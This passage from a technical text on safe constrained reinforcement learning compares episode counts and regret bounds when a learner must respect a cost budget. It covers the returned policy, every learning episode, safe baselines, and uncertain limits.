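the same as without a budget. If the returned policy must not exceed the budget at all, the number is of order

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest safety gap of any policy. Both figures leave out logarithms, and both match known lower bounds, the second after a translation from discounted problems to episodic ones.

The algorithm uses optimistic costs and changes the budget to compensate. In the first case, it raises the budget by $\varepsilon/2$. The best valid policy then has a gap of at least $\varepsilon/2$ under the raised limit, so the proof needs neither another strictly valid policy nor $\zeta$. In the second case, the algorithm lowers the budget by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, so it has to know $\zeta$, but it does not need to know a safe policy.

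Neither guarantee covers the learning episodes. The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it played, and the user draws one at random. Under the strict guarantee, the average expected cost of these policies is at most $b$, so savings in later episodes may offset overspending in earlier ones. With $H = 5$, $\zeta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm lowers the budget by only 0.01, far less than the possible error in its early cost estimates. The strict guarantee also does not apply if the user keeps only the last policy.

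An algorithm that is safe in every episode can also return a valid policy, since a mixture of valid policies is valid. We can therefore compare how much harder learning becomes when the returned policy must be safe with how much harder it becomes when every episode must be safe. The last row below converts the leading term of the DOPE+ bound, assuming that the known baseline has the largest possible gap. All figures are for 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, before constants and logarithms.

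| Requirement | Order of episodes | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned policy exceeds the budget by at most 0.1 | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Returned policy is valid | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 6.25 million | 625 million |
| Every policy during learning is valid | $S^2AH^5/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$ | 62.5 million | 6.25 billion |

Learning takes $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as many episodes if the returned policy must not violate the constraint even slightly. Applying the same requirement to every learning episode adds a factor of $S$ to the bounds, though a better analysis might remove it.

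### Whether a small gap has to slow learning

Every regret bound for learners that are safe in every episode contains the factor $1/\Delta$. Kitamura and colleagues say it is an open question whether a better algorithm could remove this factor from the $\sqrt{K}$ term. They consider a separate term of order $1/\Delta^2$ unavoidable, because earlier work proved a lower bound of that order for bandits. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ must have a regret bound that depends on the gap.

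A variant of the two-policy example suggests that the factor on $\sqrt{K}$ has to stay. The cheap action costs $0.5 - \Delta$, and the learner knows this. The dear action costs either $0.5 + \Delta$ or slightly more, $0.5 + \Delta + e$. With a budget of 0.5, the learner may use the dear action half the time in the first environment, but only with probability $\Delta/(2\Delta + e)$ in the second. If $e$ is a small fraction of $1/\sqrt{K}$, then $K$ observations cannot reliably tell the two environments apart. A learner that has to be valid in both must therefore keep to the lower probability in both. In the first environment, this costs it

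$$0.7\left(\frac12 - \frac{\Delta}{2\Delta + e}\right) \approx \frac{0.175\,e}{\Delta}$$

per episode, which adds up to order $\sqrt{K}/\Delta$. Over a million episodes with $e = 1/(4\sqrt{K})$, the loss is about 150 with a gap of 0.3 and about 4,300 with a gap of 0.01. A learner that may exceed the budget slightly avoids this loss, because it can use the dear action half the time in both environments.

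### What a safe baseline assumes

A learner needs some prior knowledge, such as a safe baseline, to stay within budget from the first episode, even though this gives it part of the answer it is supposed to find. Suppose the budget in the two-policy example is 0.4 and the learner does not know which action costs 0.2 and which costs 0.8. If it picks the first action with probability $x$, its expected cost is $0.2 + 0.6x$ in one case and $0.8 - 0.6x$ in the other. The larger of these is at least 0.5, so every first policy exceeds the budget in at least one case. Müller and colleagues therefore attribute the inability to explore an unknown environment without violations to the model rather than to their algorithm.

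The baseline may earn no reward, and the learner still has to find out which other policies are valid. In the two-policy example with a budget of 0.5, the baseline earns 0.3 per episode, and a learner that starts from it eventually earns close to 0.65.

How easy it is to find a baseline depends on the application. Stradi and colleagues argue that many real systems have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible when costs come from acting, as with an advertiser that can stop bidding. It is less plausible for a patient with a severe illness or a car in moving traffic, where doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. In such cases, the baseline would have to be an established treatment or an existing controller, with records showing that it stays within the limit.

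Underestimating the baseline's cost can make OptPess-LP exceed the budget in every episode. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the baseline's true cost is 0.55, but the learner uses a value of 0.2. OptPess-LP plays the baseline until its pessimistic cost estimate for the baseline falls below 0.35, which will almost certainly never happen.

The learner does not need the exact value of $c^0$ if it knows that the baseline is strictly valid. Liu and colleagues note that they can relax the assumption that $c^0$ is known, and Kitamura and colleagues suggest estimating the gap $\Delta$ by playing the baseline, which they expect to add little overhead. In the two-policy example, if 83 plays of the baseline have an average cost of 0.2, the learner can be 95 per cent confident that the gap is at least about 0.15. Using this figure instead of the true 0.3 at most doubles the factor $1/\Delta$.

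If nobody knows a strictly valid policy, the learner has to accept some violations. OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, needs only the expected cost of some strictly valid policy, not the policy itself. Its bound on signed violation is constant but can be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, a gap of 1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the safety margin is too large for the analysis to apply for about the first 4.6 billion episodes, and the bound allows the learner to overspend in all of them. CV-OPS has the stronger guarantee because it limits positive-part violation.

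### When the budget itself is uncertain

All these algorithms take the budget $b$ as given. In practice the limit may be uncertain too, as when the safe load of a power line depends on the weather. Suppose $b$ is the mean of a random limit between 0 and 1, and the learner observes one draw of it after each episode. It can then form a lower estimate $\underline{b}$ and an upper estimate $\overline{b}$ and adjust the two sets:

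$$\{\pi : \overline{C}^\pi \le \underline{b}\} \;\subseteq\; \{\pi : C_1^\pi(s_1) \le b\} \;\subseteq\; \{\pi : \underline{C}^\pi \le \overline{b}\}.$$

The inner set shrinks, but the learner does not have to explore to estimate the limit, since every episode provides an observation whichever policy the learner plays. After $k$ episodes the estimation error is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. By the mixing argument, this adds at most order $H\sqrt{K}/\Delta$ to the regret, so the rate in $K$ stays the same. In the two-policy example, after 1,000 uses of each action, the best policy in the inner set earns 0.60 if the learner knows the limit and 0.56 if it estimates the limit from 2,000 observations.

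The baseline now has to cost less than a limit that isn't known exactly. A zero-cost policy qualifies whenever the mean limit is positive, but any other baseline requires a reliable lower bound on the limit. A constraint on the mean also permits a policy that costs exactly $b$, and such a policy may exceed the actual limit in about half of all episodes. If the power line fails whenever the load exceeds that day's limit, the learner needs a constraint on the realised difference between load and limit.

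The problem is even harder if the learner can find out where the limit is only by exceeding it. From an episode within the limit, it learns only that the limit is at least as high as the cost incurred. A learner that must never exceed the limit can therefore use only policies it can show to be safe from prior knowledge alone, no matter how many episodes it plays.
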